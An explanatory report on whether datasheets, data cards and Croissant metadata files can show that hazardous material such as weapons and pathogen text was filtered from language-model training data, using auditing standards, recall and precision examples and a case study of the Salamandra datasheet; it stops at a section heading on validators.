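# Dataset documentation as evidence that hazardous training data was filtered

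## What would a document have to show about a hazard filter?

A large language model learns to produce text from a very large body of data, called its training corpus. Most of the corpus is used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. A corpus that broad contains some material on pathogens, chemical weapons and ways of breaking into computer networks, and the model can learn from it. Some developers therefore use hazard filtering, which means removing data from the corpus because it could teach a model dangerous capabilities.

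Developers filter hazardous data before training because later safeguards tend to leave the knowledge in the model. Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that an adversary can often use cleverly written prompts or some further training to draw an unwanted capability out of a model trained to refuse.

Anyone outside the company who wants to check that the filtering happened will normally have to start from a document, which may be very short. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists "pretraining data filtering for harmful content" as one of two parts of the developer's safety work and gives it a single paragraph. That paragraph covers duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit content, but not weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks. The report describes "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" as a future plan. A reader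 who stopped at the first sentence could easily think the developer had filtered for hazards.

### How a hazard filter works

Developers discard most raw web text because it is of little use for training, and hazard filtering is a much smaller removal on top of that. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that a filter for English leaves 28.2% of the data, a filter against repetitive pages leaves 45.3%, and DCLM-Baseline, a standard research corpus, keeps 2.1% of its source pool. Practically every developer can therefore say it "filtered" its data, so an auditor can learn almost nothing about hazards from that statement alone.

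A typical hazard filter starts with a blocklist, a list of words or phrases used to flag or remove documents. Matching strings takes little compute, which matters for a corpus of some 410 million documents, like the one in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). But it is crude, because a news report about a hospital outbreak shares much of its vocabulary with a laboratory protocol for growing the same virus. The flagged documents therefore go to a classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled examples, which scores how likely each document is to be hazardous. The developer sets a classifier threshold and removes any document that scores above it. The rest of the corpus goes to training, including every document the blocklist never flagged.

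If the blocklist flags 95% of the hazardous documents and the classifier then catches 90% of those, the two stages together remove 85.5%. A developer who published only the classifier's 90% figure would overstate how much hazardous data was removed.

Not every filter has both stages. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic scored every document in the corpus for content on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had compared six scoring methods, from matching the names of dangerous agents to giving a large model written rules. The large model did best in their tests, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used a much smaller one.

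Recall and precision measure how well any such filter performs. Suppose a corpus of 1,000,000 documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and the filter removes 3,000 documents, 900 of them hazardous. Recall is the share of hazardous documents that the filter removed, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Precision is the share of removed documents that were actually hazardous, here 900 out of 3,000, or 30%. The filter leaves 100 hazardous documents in the training data and removes 2,100 harmless ones. With a higher threshold, it might remove only 1,000 documents, 700 of them hazardous. Precision would then rise to 70% and recall would fall to 70%.

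Other ways of reporting performance can mislead. In the example, the first filter sorts 99.78% of all documents correctly, but a filter that removed nothing would score 99.9%. The mix of documents in the test matters just as much. On a test of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, the same filter would remove about 900 hazardous documents and two harmless ones, for a precision of 99.8%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.95 on this balanced test and 0.45 on the corpus.

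Chen and colleagues had no labelled real documents, so they tested their classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the purpose. They reported F1 scores of 0.94 for the small classifier and 0.96 for the large one. When they filtered with the small classifier and then the large one, the model trained on the remaining data did slightly better on questions about weapons than a model trained with no filtering. They suggested that real pretraining documents may differ from the synthetic ones. They also read samples of the flagged documents and found them to be of the harmful kind they were looking for, but that check is evidence only about precision. Estimating recall requires reading documents that the filter kept, and in the example above, a reader would have to read about 10,000 of those to expect to find one hazardous document.

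A filter can also act on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model processes, rather than on whole documents. Rathi and Radford compared the two approaches in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested two token-level techniques that both avoid training the model to predict medical tokens. Loss masking leaves those tokens in the text as context, while removal replaces them with a placeholder. At the largest scale, the model trained with removal was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Even a weak classifier could be effective if they lowered its threshold to catch more medical tokens, though this also caught more harmless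 ones and somewhat weakened the model's other abilities.

The unit of filtering affects what an auditor can look for. A token-level filter may remove no documents, so a count of removed documents would be meaningless. Under loss masking, the hazardous passages would still be in the files, and only the labels and the training code would show that a filter was used. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with suppression, which uses text from the unwanted domain (again medicine) to train the model away from that knowledge. Hazardous text in such a training run could be there on purpose, so a record would have to cover both the filtering and the suppression.

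### What auditors count as evidence

Financial auditors face the same difficulty, since they must judge a company's statements largely from the company's own papers. In the United States, they follow *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of listed companies. *AS 1105* defines evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach a conclusion, whether it supports or contradicts management. Evidence must be both sufficient, a measure of its quantity, and appropriate, a measure of its quality. Auditors need more evidence when the risk of a false statement is higher and less when the evidence is better, but gathering more poor evidence does not make up for its low quality.

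Quality has two parts, relevance and reliability. Relevance is the logical connection between a piece of evidence and the statement at issue, and it depends on the direction in which the auditor tests. *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026), the New Zealand External Reporting Board's (XRB) version of ISA 500, illustrates this with unpaid bills. To test whether a company has recorded too few debts, the auditor has to look at later payments, unpaid invoices and suppliers' statements, because the recorded debts won't show what was left out. Similarly, reading the documents a filter removed won't reveal the hazardous ones it missed.

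The PCAOB offers a rough ranking of evidence by reliability. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it, evidence that auditors obtain themselves is more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, and originals are more reliable than copies or conversions. XRB adds that a written record from the time of a meeting is more reliable than a later oral account. This is probably because whoever writes a company's summary chooses what goes into it, usually has an interest in how it reads, and may get something wrong. Honest summaries can also be inconsistent. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the filter of the same name, first describes documents with two or more blocklisted terms as "rejected" and a few sentences later as "escalated" to a classifier. Only the results section, further down the post,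 explains that the team rejected flagged documents outright in some filtering runs and passed them to the classifier in others. XRB warns that the ranking has exceptions, since an independent source who does not know the subject may be worth very little.

Auditors can therefore use company records as evidence, but the PCAOB requires them to test the records' accuracy and completeness, or the company's controls over accuracy and completeness, and to judge whether the records are precise and detailed enough for the purpose. Asking staff is not enough by itself. One stronger method is reperformance, in which the auditor independently repeats a procedure that company staff performed. The details of the international rules may change, since the IAASB (2026), which writes ISA 500, put a revision out for consultation in August.

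*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applied this way of thinking to AI companies and proposed four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on formal statements by company staff and cannot detect gaps between documentation and practice. At the next level, they still use the company's documents to save time but draw their conclusions mainly from direct evidence gathered over months. The cost rises from $300,000–$600,000 at the lowest level to $1 million or more at the next, though the paper describes these estimates as very uncertain. A check of a hazard filter that relied on documents alone would reach the lowest level at best.

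The comparison with accounting is limited because an auditor can count cash and accountants broadly agree on what a debt is, but there is no settled definition of a hazardous document. Much of biology is useful to both vaccine makers and attackers. A hazard filter's error rate is always measured against someone's labels, so the auditor has to examine those labels too.

### Five claims to test

When a developer states that it filtered hazards out of its training data, the statement bundles together five separate claims:

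1. The filter existed as described.
2. The developer applied it to all the data it should have covered.
3. It removed what the developer meant it to remove, at a stated error rate.
4. The filtered output is the data on which the developer trained the model.
5. Somebody made the record at the time, and nobody has altered it since.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. An excellent filter may have run over only half of the files, and even a complete run has no effect on the model if training uses a copy of the corpus made before filtering.

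A document can most easily show that the filter exists. An auditor who has the blocklist, classifier, threshold and code can rerun the filter on a sample and compare the results, which accountants call reperformance. A description that gives neither a threshold nor a list of targeted topics is too vague for anyone to prove false.

Coverage corresponds to what the PCAOB calls completeness, the assertion that everything that belongs in the accounts is there. To test it, the auditor has to start from a list of everything that went into training and trace each item back to the filter. A log of filtered files can show that the filter ran on those files, but it cannot reveal a batch of scientific papers that the developer bought late and added without filtering.

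A usable record of the filter's error rate would need to include recall and precision, the test documents used to measure them, the proportion of those documents that were hazardous, and the source of their labels. It would also need to make clear whether the figures describe one stage or the whole filter.

A document would have to show that the filtered data is the same data the model was trained on. Brundage and colleagues ask auditors at their second level to verify that the systems they examine are the ones the company deploys, and training data needs the same check. An exact list of the filtered files would help, with a digest for each (a short string computed from a file that changes if the file changes), provided that the training run produced a matching list of the files it read.

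The age of the record matters because a developer who describes a filter two years later, perhaps after a public controversy, knows which answer would be welcome. XRB notes that some electronic information also becomes irretrievable after a certain period, so auditors may need to ask a company in advance to keep it. The record's integrity matters too. The PCAOB does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, but it requires further work when there are signs of undisclosed changes.

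Most existing dataset documentation was designed to help people make decisions about using a dataset, and it is only fair to keep that purpose in mind when applying these tests. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes standard questions that prompt a dataset's creators to reflect on their work and help other people decide whether to use it. The January 2020 draft expressly rules out use as "verification or proof of a dataset's composition", and also excludes provenance and version tracking. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents structured summaries for readers, from engineers to policy staff, who have to make decisions about a dataset. These summaries were meant to be open to evaluation by third parties, but their purpose was still informed choice. People choosing a dataset can generally assume that its creator wants to be understood.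 Neither format was designed for auditors, who have to allow for developers who gain from a favourable answer.

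## What do datasheets and data cards record about filtering?

Electronics manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component, listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset creators do the same, and wrote questions for them to answer. They posted a first draft in March 2018 and revised the questions for about two years. They tested the questions on two well-known research datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. They also gave the questions to product teams at two large American technology companies and asked lawyers to review them. *Communications of the ACM* published their article in 2021.

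The final version of "Datasheets for Datasets" has 50 questions, which dataset creators answer in their own words. The questions follow the stages of a dataset's life: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The final version omits the January 2020 draft's warning that a datasheet is not proof of a dataset's composition. This change doesn't help an auditor, because the questions about processing are practically the same in both versions.

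### The datasheet questions that touch on filtering

Most of what a datasheet can reveal about a filter comes from the answers to three questions on preprocessing, cleaning and labelling. One is whether the dataset's creators did any such work, with a request to describe it. The question lists six examples, including "removal of instances", where an instance is a single item in the dataset, such as a document. A developer could answer this question by writing "we removed low-quality and harmful documents".

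The other two questions are whether the creators saved the raw data and whether the processing software is available, with links if so. The answers matter a great deal to an auditor, who could run the software on the raw data and compare the result with the finished corpus. Gebru and colleagues included the questions so that users could judge whether the processing suits their task. Their example is that text stored as a "bag of words" is unsuitable for tasks that depend on word order. A user making that judgment has little need to know how many documents a filter missed.

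One of the composition questions covers information missing from individual items, but a note excludes "intentionally removed information". Hazard filtering is intentional, so a developer who reads the note literally should leave it out of the answer. The same note lists redacted text as an example of what might count. This makes it unclear whether to report a token-level filter, because replacing dangerous words with a placeholder closely resembles redaction but is also deliberate.

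Another composition question is whether the dataset contains data that might be "offensive, insulting, threatening, or might otherwise cause anxiety" to someone viewing it. The answer depends on how a reader would react. A dry laboratory protocol for growing a virus would upset almost no one, so a developer could truthfully answer "no" about a corpus full of hazardous biology. The question is also about what the dataset contains, so an answer need not mention anything the developer removed.

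A careful developer could describe a hazard filter in answers to a few other questions. Gebru and colleagues ask whether the dataset is a sample from a larger set and, if it is unrepresentative, why. They suggest withheld instances as one possible reason. They also ask how many instances the finished dataset contains, but not how many there were before filtering. They ask in the distribution section whether export controls apply to any of the data. This is probably the closest the datasheet comes to asking about dangerous knowledge, since governments restrict the export of some technical information about weapons.

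Gebru and colleagues ask how a dataset's creators validated their collection methods, whether these were sensors, software or human work, but they don't ask how the creators validated their cleaning methods. Their questions would therefore prompt a developer to report tests of the program that downloaded the web pages, but not tests of the filter that sorted them.

None of the 50 questions is about a classifier threshold, the number of documents removed, an error rate or a file digest. The closest to a digest is a question about whether the dataset has a digital object identifier, a permanent reference like those publishers give journal articles. The identifier helps people find and cite a dataset, but it stays the same if someone alters a file.

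Blank answers are hard to interpret too. Gebru and colleagues tell creators to skip questions that do not apply, and to answer as many as they can rather than give up on the datasheet. In their own example, for the film reviews, they marked some answers as unknown because other people had made the dataset. This is a sensible way to get people started, but an auditor cannot tell whether a blank means no filter, a filter that the developer forgot to record, or one that the developer would rather not discuss. Gebru and colleagues also expect some questions to be less relevant to product teams that build internal datasets for proprietary models, which are the kind of datasets that an auditor of a large AI company would examine.

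### What data cards add

Pushkarna and colleagues developed data cards at Google over 24 months, working with 12 teams that produced 22 cards. A card is a grid of blocks, each with a title, a question and a space for the answer. The answer can be text, a number, a table, a chart or a choice from a list. The blocks become more detailed from left to right, so a manager can stop reading sooner than an engineer.

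Pushkarna and colleagues divide the questions into three levels of detail, which they call telescopes, periscopes and microscopes. For example, with sensitive human attributes such as race or religion, a telescope question is whether the dataset contains any, a periscope question is whether the creators collected each one on purpose, and a microscope question is why they included it and how that might affect the use of the dataset. In their experience, telescope questions were the easiest to answer and the least useful, while microscope questions were the hardest, because people had to put into words what they knew but had never written down.

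This structure would suit a hazard filter well, but somebody would have to write the questions. A telescope question could be whether the developer removed hazardous material, a periscope question could cover the threshold and the number of documents removed, and a microscope question could cover the reasons for that threshold. Pushkarna and colleagues list 31 themes for a card. Filtering appears twice, among the criteria for collecting data and among the steps for cleaning it, but the list does not include thresholds, removal counts, error rates or digests.

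The Data Cards paper also offers a planning tool called OFTEn, which sorts questions by stage in a dataset's life and places filtering under "transformations". For each stage, a team can ask who, what, when, where, why and how. A team that did this thoroughly for a hazard filter would record who chose the threshold and when the filter ran, but each team decides whether to do so.

A data card can report no excluded data even when the dataset was filtered. One of the published cards describes 100,000 images for testing whether computer vision systems treat people fairly. Under "excluded data", the team wrote that there was none. But according to the selection criteria in the neighbouring field, the team admitted only images labelled as containing at least one person, which excludes images without people in the ordinary sense of the word. The team seems to have counted only data dropped after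 selection. A developer who screened out hazardous pages while choosing web data could give the same answer in good faith.

The card also gives exact figures, which are more useful because readers can check them against each other. The team drew 70,000 images from a pool of 9,011,219 and 30,000 from a pool of 167,056. The pools total about 9.18 million images, but elsewhere the card gives the source as about 9.9 million. The discrepancy is probably a harmless slip.

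Pushkarna and colleagues wanted teams to write the card while building the dataset, which would make it a record from the time, but in both of their case studies the team started the card after finishing the dataset. The shared documents used for drafting kept a history of every edit, which would help an auditor check when someone wrote an answer. Outside readers can't see that history because the teams published their cards as static PDFs.

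The review process for data cards also did little to establish accuracy. At first, Pushkarna and colleagues gave each new card two reviewers who had never worked with the dataset. Later reviewers rated cards from "poor" to "outstanding" on qualities such as accountability and usefulness. Such reviewers can judge whether a card is clear and seems complete, but cannot easily tell whether it is true. Pushkarna and colleagues found that creators often copied a finished card for a similar dataset instead of starting from the template, and copied inaccurate answers with it. Copying could likewise put a description of one corpus's hazard filter on the card of an unfiltered corpus.

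### A real datasheet: Salamandra

*Salamandra Technical Report* (Gonzalez-Agirre, Pàmies and colleagues, 2025) includes a long datasheet that follows the questions of Gebru and colleagues. The team at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained the Salamandra language models on text in 35 European languages and on computer code. The team did not claim in the datasheet to have filtered out material on weapons, pathogens or cyberattacks. The datasheet is therefore a test of how well the format documents other filters, namely those for quality and for harmful or adult content.

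| Subject | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Quality filter | Removed any document that scored below 0.8 in a processing program called CURATE |
| Harmful or adult content | Filtered documents from Colossal OSCAR, a collection of web pages, using a perplexity-based score named "harmful_pp"; no threshold given |
| Raw data | Did not keep it |
| Software | Open source |
| Number of documents | Percentages for the main languages, but no total |
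| Distribution | Will not release the dataset |

Of the five claims an auditor would want to test, the datasheet best supports the claim that the filter exists. Anyone can download CURATE, run it on some text and see which documents fall below 0.8. The harmful-content score is harder to check. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Harmful pages tend to score low if the model was trained on similar pages and high if it was trained on clean text. To repeat the team's decisions, an auditor needs to know what the model was trained on and where the team set the cut-off, but the datasheet gives neither. It also gives no version number for either program, so the auditor would have to assume that today's code is the code the team ran.

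The datasheet conflicts with the rest of the report about which sources the team filtered. The team presents both filters in the datasheet as steps for web documents, but Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues write in the main text that CURATE handled every source except Colossal OSCAR, including collections that did not come from general web crawls. They also give a threshold of 0.2, not 0.8, for three Spanish collections of biomedical, scientific and legal text. The team may have used 0.2 when it assembled those collections and applied 0.8 later, but a reader cannot tell whether it did.

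The harmful-content score covered only Colossal OSCAR, and the description of CURATE includes no step for harmful content. If that description is complete, the biomedical and scientific collections, where an auditor would first look for hazardous biology, went through no harmful-content filter.

The datasheet contains no error rate for either filter, though the team admits that it could not find all the adult material without removing too much else. The team does answer the question about validating collection methods, describing tests of its web crawlers and checks that downloaded files were complete. It would probably have reported tests of its filters, or admitted to having none, if the form had included a question about them.

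The datasheet also contains nothing, such as a list of files or their digests, to connect the filtered corpus to the training run. Records that might have helped did exist, but no datasheet question would have led the team to mention them. According to the main text, the team converted the corpus into binary files with index files, which held information about each dataset and document. The training software then read these index files.

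The team collected and processed the data between April 2023 and April 2024, and the report dates from 2025. The individual answers are undated. Some may come from notes made at the time and others from memory a year later.

### What the missing raw data rules out

Because the team did not keep the raw data, an auditor cannot repeat the filtering from start to finish and compare the results. The auditor also cannot count the removed documents or read a sample of them, and so cannot measure the filter's precision.

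An auditor with only the filtered corpus also cannot estimate recall, because recall depends on how many hazardous documents the filter caught as well as how many it missed. The missed documents are still in the corpus, so the auditor could estimate their number from a sample. In the earlier example, the auditor could estimate that the filter missed 100 hazardous documents, but would not know whether it had caught 900, for a recall of 90%, or nine, for a recall of about 8%.

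An auditor could still run some checks. With access to the finished corpus, the auditor could run CURATE over it again, and any document that scored below 0.8 would be evidence of a gap in coverage or a different setting. Part of the raw data may also be recoverable, because the report lists the 20 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, behind the Colossal OSCAR data. An auditor could in principle download those snapshots and repeat the filtering. That would not work for pages the Salamandra team crawled itself, which may have changed since, or for text that partners supplied under private agreements.

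Developers can have good reasons for deleting raw data. Storage is expensive at this scale, and Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues name disk space as one limit on which sources they could use. Documents removed by a hazard filter are also risky to keep, because together they would form a ready-made collection of dangerous text. But deleting them also destroys the best evidence that the filter worked.

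### Proposals to extend the datasheet

In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed the research on machine-learning documentation and concluded that security was largely absent from it. Appel proposed new datasheet questions under motivation, preprocessing, uses and maintenance. They cover whether the dataset's purpose makes it a likely target, whether its creators took measures against adversarial attacks, whether there is a list of known attacks on it, and whether it will receive security updates.

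Appel is concerned with attacks on datasets and models, such as poisoning, in which someone plants data to corrupt what a model learns. The measures Appel mentions for the preprocessing question include "training data sanitization", but this is meant to counter such attacks, and an accurate paper on how a virus spreads is not one. A developer could therefore answer all the new questions well without removing any hazardous biology from the training corpus. The questions also don't cover thresholds, counts or error rates.

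Appel raises two problems that would also affect hazard filters. First, published security details can help attackers, and a public blocklist would show people which words to avoid to get hazardous text past the filter. Developers could instead show the list to auditors in confidence. Second, the person filling in the form may lack the necessary information, which could lead to false answers. Nobody has yet tested whether the new questions improve security, and Appel suggests doing so by attacking systems documented with and without them.

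The older *Data Readiness Report* (Afzal, Rajmohan and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to what an auditor needs. It proposes a report, produced largely automatically by software, that records each operation on the data, the order of the operations, and who changed what at which stage. The report also compares the latest version of the data with the original in a summary. Afzal and colleagues proposed it because data scientists, they observed, spend around 80% of their time preparing data and leave hardly any record of what they did. When they compared documentation formats, they marked datasheets as lacking both a history of operations and a record of how people fixed quality problems.

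Such a report would be much stronger evidence that a hazard filter ran, and of when it ran, than a written description would be. The comparison between versions should also show how many documents were removed. But Afzal and colleagues were interested in data quality, and they list problems such as missing values, outliers and wrong labels. Their log would not show how many hazardous documents a filter missed.

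Their report also covers only the work done before data enters the machine-learning pipeline, so it does not show which files the training run later used. It depends on everyone using a platform that tracks their actions, so it would omit any data that a colleague added another way.

### The case for free text

Gebru and colleagues had good reasons for leaving the answers open, and they describe their questions as a starting point that creators should adapt. Datasets vary so much that a form designed for web text would suit medical scans or court records badly. Even within hazard filtering, a required field for "documents removed" would not fit a token-level filter.

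"Datasheets for Datasets" objects to automating datasheets because creators should think about what they are doing while they can still change it. It advises creators to read the preprocessing questions before they start preprocessing and to answer them once they finish.

Some evidence suggests that writing documentation does have this effect. One of the teams that worked with Pushkarna and colleagues spent about 20 hours on a card for a translation dataset. The work led the team to rethink some of its design decisions, which made the project longer. On the card for the fairness images, about 40% of the age labels were "unknown", and reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. In the discussion that followed, many of the unknowns turned out to be people who appeared very small in the picture, and the team added a section to explain this. Both examples come from the designers of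 the format, who call their evidence anecdotal, but the effect is plausible. A team that had to describe its hazard filter might discover that nobody had decided whether vaccine research counted as hazardous.

An auditor would want some free text, because no number can explain a filtering decision. But open questions make it easy to give vague answers, and some developers have reason to do so. In their January 2020 draft, Gebru and colleagues wrote that creators must be "as transparent and forthcoming as possible" for datasheets to be useful. They also warned that a datasheet could expose an organisation to legal risks, and a lawyer who read that warning would probably advise giving the shortest true answer.

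After legal advice, "Datasheets for Datasets" dropped questions about whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead, so that creators would not have to make legal judgements. The same change would partly help with filtering. "Did you remove harmful content?" requires creators to judge what is harmful and how much removal is enough, so a datasheet could instead ask "What was the threshold?", which has a definite answer.

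Pushkarna and colleagues recommend automating the fields where accuracy matters most and having people write about assumptions and reasons. For a hazard filter, the filtering software could supply the threshold and the removal count, and the team could explain what it had treated as hazardous and why.

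## What can a Croissant file say about filtering?

Filtering software can fill in part of a record only if the record is in a format that programs can read and write. Croissant is the main format of this kind for machine-learning datasets. It comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that maintains shared standards for machine learning. MLCommons (2024) published version 1.0 in March 2024, and version 1.1 followed in January 2026. The main purpose of a Croissant file is to let people find a dataset through a search engine and load it into a training program with a few lines of code. The file describes the data but normally does not contain it.

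### The parts of a Croissant file

Developers write Croissant files in JSON-LD. JSON is a plain-text notation that pairs names with values, such as `"name": "my-corpus"`. JSON-LD adds a block called the context, which links each name to a published vocabulary, so that "license" or "creator" has the same meaning in every file. Croissant takes most of its basic terms from schema.org, a vocabulary that website owners use to describe their pages to search engines.

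MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) has three layers. The dataset layer holds general facts such as the name and licence. The file layer lists the files, either individually or by a pattern, such as every file ending in ".jpg". The record layer describes their contents. In a text corpus, each record might be one document, with one field for the text and another for the web address it came from.

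MLCommons requires ten properties for every dataset: the context, the type, the Croissant version, a name, a description, a licence, a web address, a creator, a publication date and the list of files. None of them concerns processing, so a developer can publish a valid Croissant file for a filtered corpus without mentioning the filter.

The specification also lets developers filter a group of files with "includes" and "excludes" patterns, which determine which files in an archive count as part of the dataset. The excluded files stay in the archive, so an exclusion pattern is not evidence that anyone deleted anything. A program that ignored the patterns could still train on those files.

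### Free text in the Responsible AI extension

MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) is an optional extension to Croissant for what the consortium calls responsible AI. It draws on several older formats, including data cards, and adds 20 properties, 19 of which take free text and one of which takes dates.

A hazard filter fits most naturally under `dataPreprocessingProtocol`, which covers the steps that make collected data usable for a model. MLCommons gives "filtering out incomplete entries" as an example. There is also `dataManipulationProtocol`, but MLCommons doesn't explain how manipulation differs from preprocessing. A developer could also mention removed documents under `dataCollectionMissingData`, which, unlike the datasheet, doesn't exclude intentional removals. The original corpus would go under `dataCollectionRawData`.

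A description of a filter can appear in many different places in a Croissant file. One of MLCommons' own examples is a set of satellite images of burned land. Its creators filtered the images by hand for cloud cover and missing data, but they described this in the general `dataCollection` property, and the example has no preprocessing entry. The `dataCollectionType` property, for which MLCommons recommends values such as "Surveys" or "Web Scraping", contains the number of images instead. A person could find the filter by reading the whole file, but a program that gathered only the preprocessing entries from thousands of datasets would miss it. The file also omits the number of images rejected.

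Four of the properties, grouped under "AI safety and fairness evaluation", cover social impact, biases, limitations and uses. None is specifically about dangerous knowledge, though a developer could mention a hazard filter in the answer on social impact.

### Provenance in version 1.1

Version 1.1 added a more structured way to record a dataset's history. MLCommons recommends PROV-O, a provenance vocabulary from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV-O has three basic categories: entities, such as datasets and files; activities, which produce or change entities; and agents, the people or programs responsible. A developer can link a dataset to its source with `wasDerivedFrom`, to the activity that produced it with `wasGeneratedBy`, and to an agent with `wasAttributedTo`. Activities can also have start and end times.

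These links can apply to a whole dataset, a file, a field or a single value. In MLCommons' examples, a deliberately corrupted version of the image collection ImageNet links to the original, a downloaded file links to the web crawl that fetched it, and a column of labels links to the program that wrote them. For single values, an extra column can identify the person who chose each label.

Describing single values may be the most useful way to document a hazard filter. A developer could store each document's classifier score next to its text and record which version of the classifier produced it. An auditor could then check that no remaining document scored above the threshold, and rerun the classifier on a sample to see whether the scores were genuine. With loss masking, which leaves the hazardous tokens in the files, the developer could describe the mask the same way. Removed documents no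 longer have a row in the corpus, so the developer would need to list them separately.

One person can write the whole chain of custody in a Croissant file afterwards, including the start and end times, and the format does not require a signature from anyone, whereas in a police evidence room each person signs for an item on receiving it. An auditor therefore has to trust whoever wrote the file, unless there are other records to compare it with. For hazard filtering, MLCommons was too generous when it announced version 1.1 and wrote that the format "enables chain-of-custody checks and audits" and provides a detailed audit trail. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write the new version, made a similar claim.

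### A filtered corpus in Croissant

Take the earlier example of a filter that removed 3,000 documents from a corpus of 1,000,000 and caught 90% of the hazardous ones. A developer could describe it like this, leaving out some of the required properties for brevity:

```json
{
  "@context": {
    "@vocab": "http://schema.org/",
    "cr": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/",
    "rai": "http://mlcommons.org/croissant/RAI/",
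    "prov": "http://www.w3.org/ns/prov#",
    "haz": "https://example.org/hazard-terms#"
  },
  "@type": "Dataset",
  "name": "corpus-filtered",
  "prov:wasDerivedFrom": { "@id": "https://example.org/corpus-raw" },
  "prov:wasAttributedTo": {
    "@type": "prov:Agent",
    "prov:label": "hazard-classifier 3.0"
  },
  "prov:wasGeneratedBy": {
    "@type": "prov:Activity",
    "prov:label": "Hazard filtering",
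    "prov:startedAtTime": "2026-03-02T09:00:00Z",
    "prov:endedAtTime": "2026-03-04T17:30:00Z",
    "haz:threshold": 0.8,
    "haz:documentsRemoved": 3000,
    "haz:recall": 0.9,
    "haz:blocklistVersion": "2.1"
  },
  "rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol": "Removed documents on weapons and pathogens."
}
```

The terms that begin with `prov:` and `rai:` belong to existing vocabularies. The four that begin with `haz:` are made up, because neither Croissant nor PROV-O has an equivalent for any of them.

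| Fact | Where it can go | Does a term exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Which corpus went into the filter | `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | Yes |
| When the step began and ended | `prov:startedAtTime`, `prov:endedAtTime` | Yes |
| Which person or program was responsible | `prov:wasAttributedTo` | Yes |
| That the step was a hazard filter | A label on the activity | Only for a free-text label |
| What counted as hazardous | `rai:dataPreprocessingProtocol` | Only for free text |
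| Threshold, removal count, recall, blocklist version | Free text or an outside vocabulary | No |

A program could therefore find every dataset derived from a given corpus if developers had filled in the links. But it could not reliably find every dataset with a hazard filter, because developers might label that step "Hazard filtering", "CBRN removal" or "safety cleaning".

Croissant lets developers use terms from any outside vocabulary, but MLCommons leaves it "up to the consumer" of the file to interpret them, so software may ignore them. For example, Croissant Baker, a tool from the MIT laboratory MIT-LCP, adds a few of the lab's own properties to the files it produces. According to the tool's documentation, the main Croissant library, mlcroissant, accepts these properties without reading them. If the library treats other outside terms the same way, a developer who typed a recall of 9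 instead of 0.9 would get no error message.

Developers can also use the same outside term to mean different things. One might use `haz:recall` for the classifier alone and another for the whole filter, which in an earlier example was the difference between 90% and 85.5%. A shared vocabulary with precise definitions would solve this. Medicine already has one for a different purpose, the Data Use Ontology, which gives fixed codes to conditions of use such as "general research use". MLCommons shows how to put those codes in a Croissant file and invites extensions for particular fields. Somebody could publish a set of hazard-filtering terms without changing Croissant, though developers would still have to agree to use them.

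The number of documents left after filtering is easier to record. MLCommons shows how to use a term from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to attach a record count to a dataset. If the unfiltered and filtered corpora each had a Croissant file with a count, an auditor could compare the difference with the claimed removal count.

### Limits on identifying files

To connect a filtered corpus to a training run, an auditor needs to know that the run used the same files. Croissant has a property for this, `sha256`, which holds a file's SHA-256 digest. MLCommons strongly recommends digests for versioned datasets but does not require them.

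MLCommons advises against giving digests to files that will change. Its example is a collection of stock prices with one file per year. The files for past years should have digests, but the current year's file, which grows every day, should not have one until the year is over. The dataset's version number should also stay the same when new data arrives, unless its structure or meaning changes. Leaving out the digest helps people who load the data, because an outdated digest can stop the loading with an error, but these rules would make an auditor's work harder. If a developer added newly crawled web pages to a corpus every week, the newest file could have no digest and the corpus could keep its old version number, so neither would show whether the new pages had arrived before or after the filter ran.

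Developers can avoid the problem by writing each file once and never changing it. MLCommons also describes this approach, using the example of a separate file of stock prices for each day. A developer could freeze a copy of the corpus before each training run and compute digests for that copy.

A large corpus may consist of thousands of files, which are much easier to describe with one pattern, such as `train/*.parquet`, than to list. But the pattern also matches any file that somebody adds to the folder later, including an unfiltered one. If the files are inside a single archive, a digest of the archive solves this problem. Otherwise the developer needs to list every file with its own digest.

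Published Croissant files often lack usable digests. Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues (*Croissant Baker*, 2026) uploaded seven datasets to the data-sharing websites Hugging Face and Kaggle and examined the Croissant files that the websites generated. Kaggle gave one digest for the whole archive, computed with an older method called MD5. That is enough to catch an accidental change but not to rule out dishonesty, because people can deliberately construct two different files with the same MD5 digest. Hugging Face gave a placeholder link instead of a digest. In the example in Hugging Face's *Get Croissant metadata*, the value of `sha256` is the web address of a GitHub discussion about Croissant.

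Hugging Face stores datasets with Git, which keeps its own digests of each version, so an auditor might be able to recover the missing information from Git. However, the Croissant file in the example links to a branch, whose contents can change, rather than to a fixed version.

### What a validator tests

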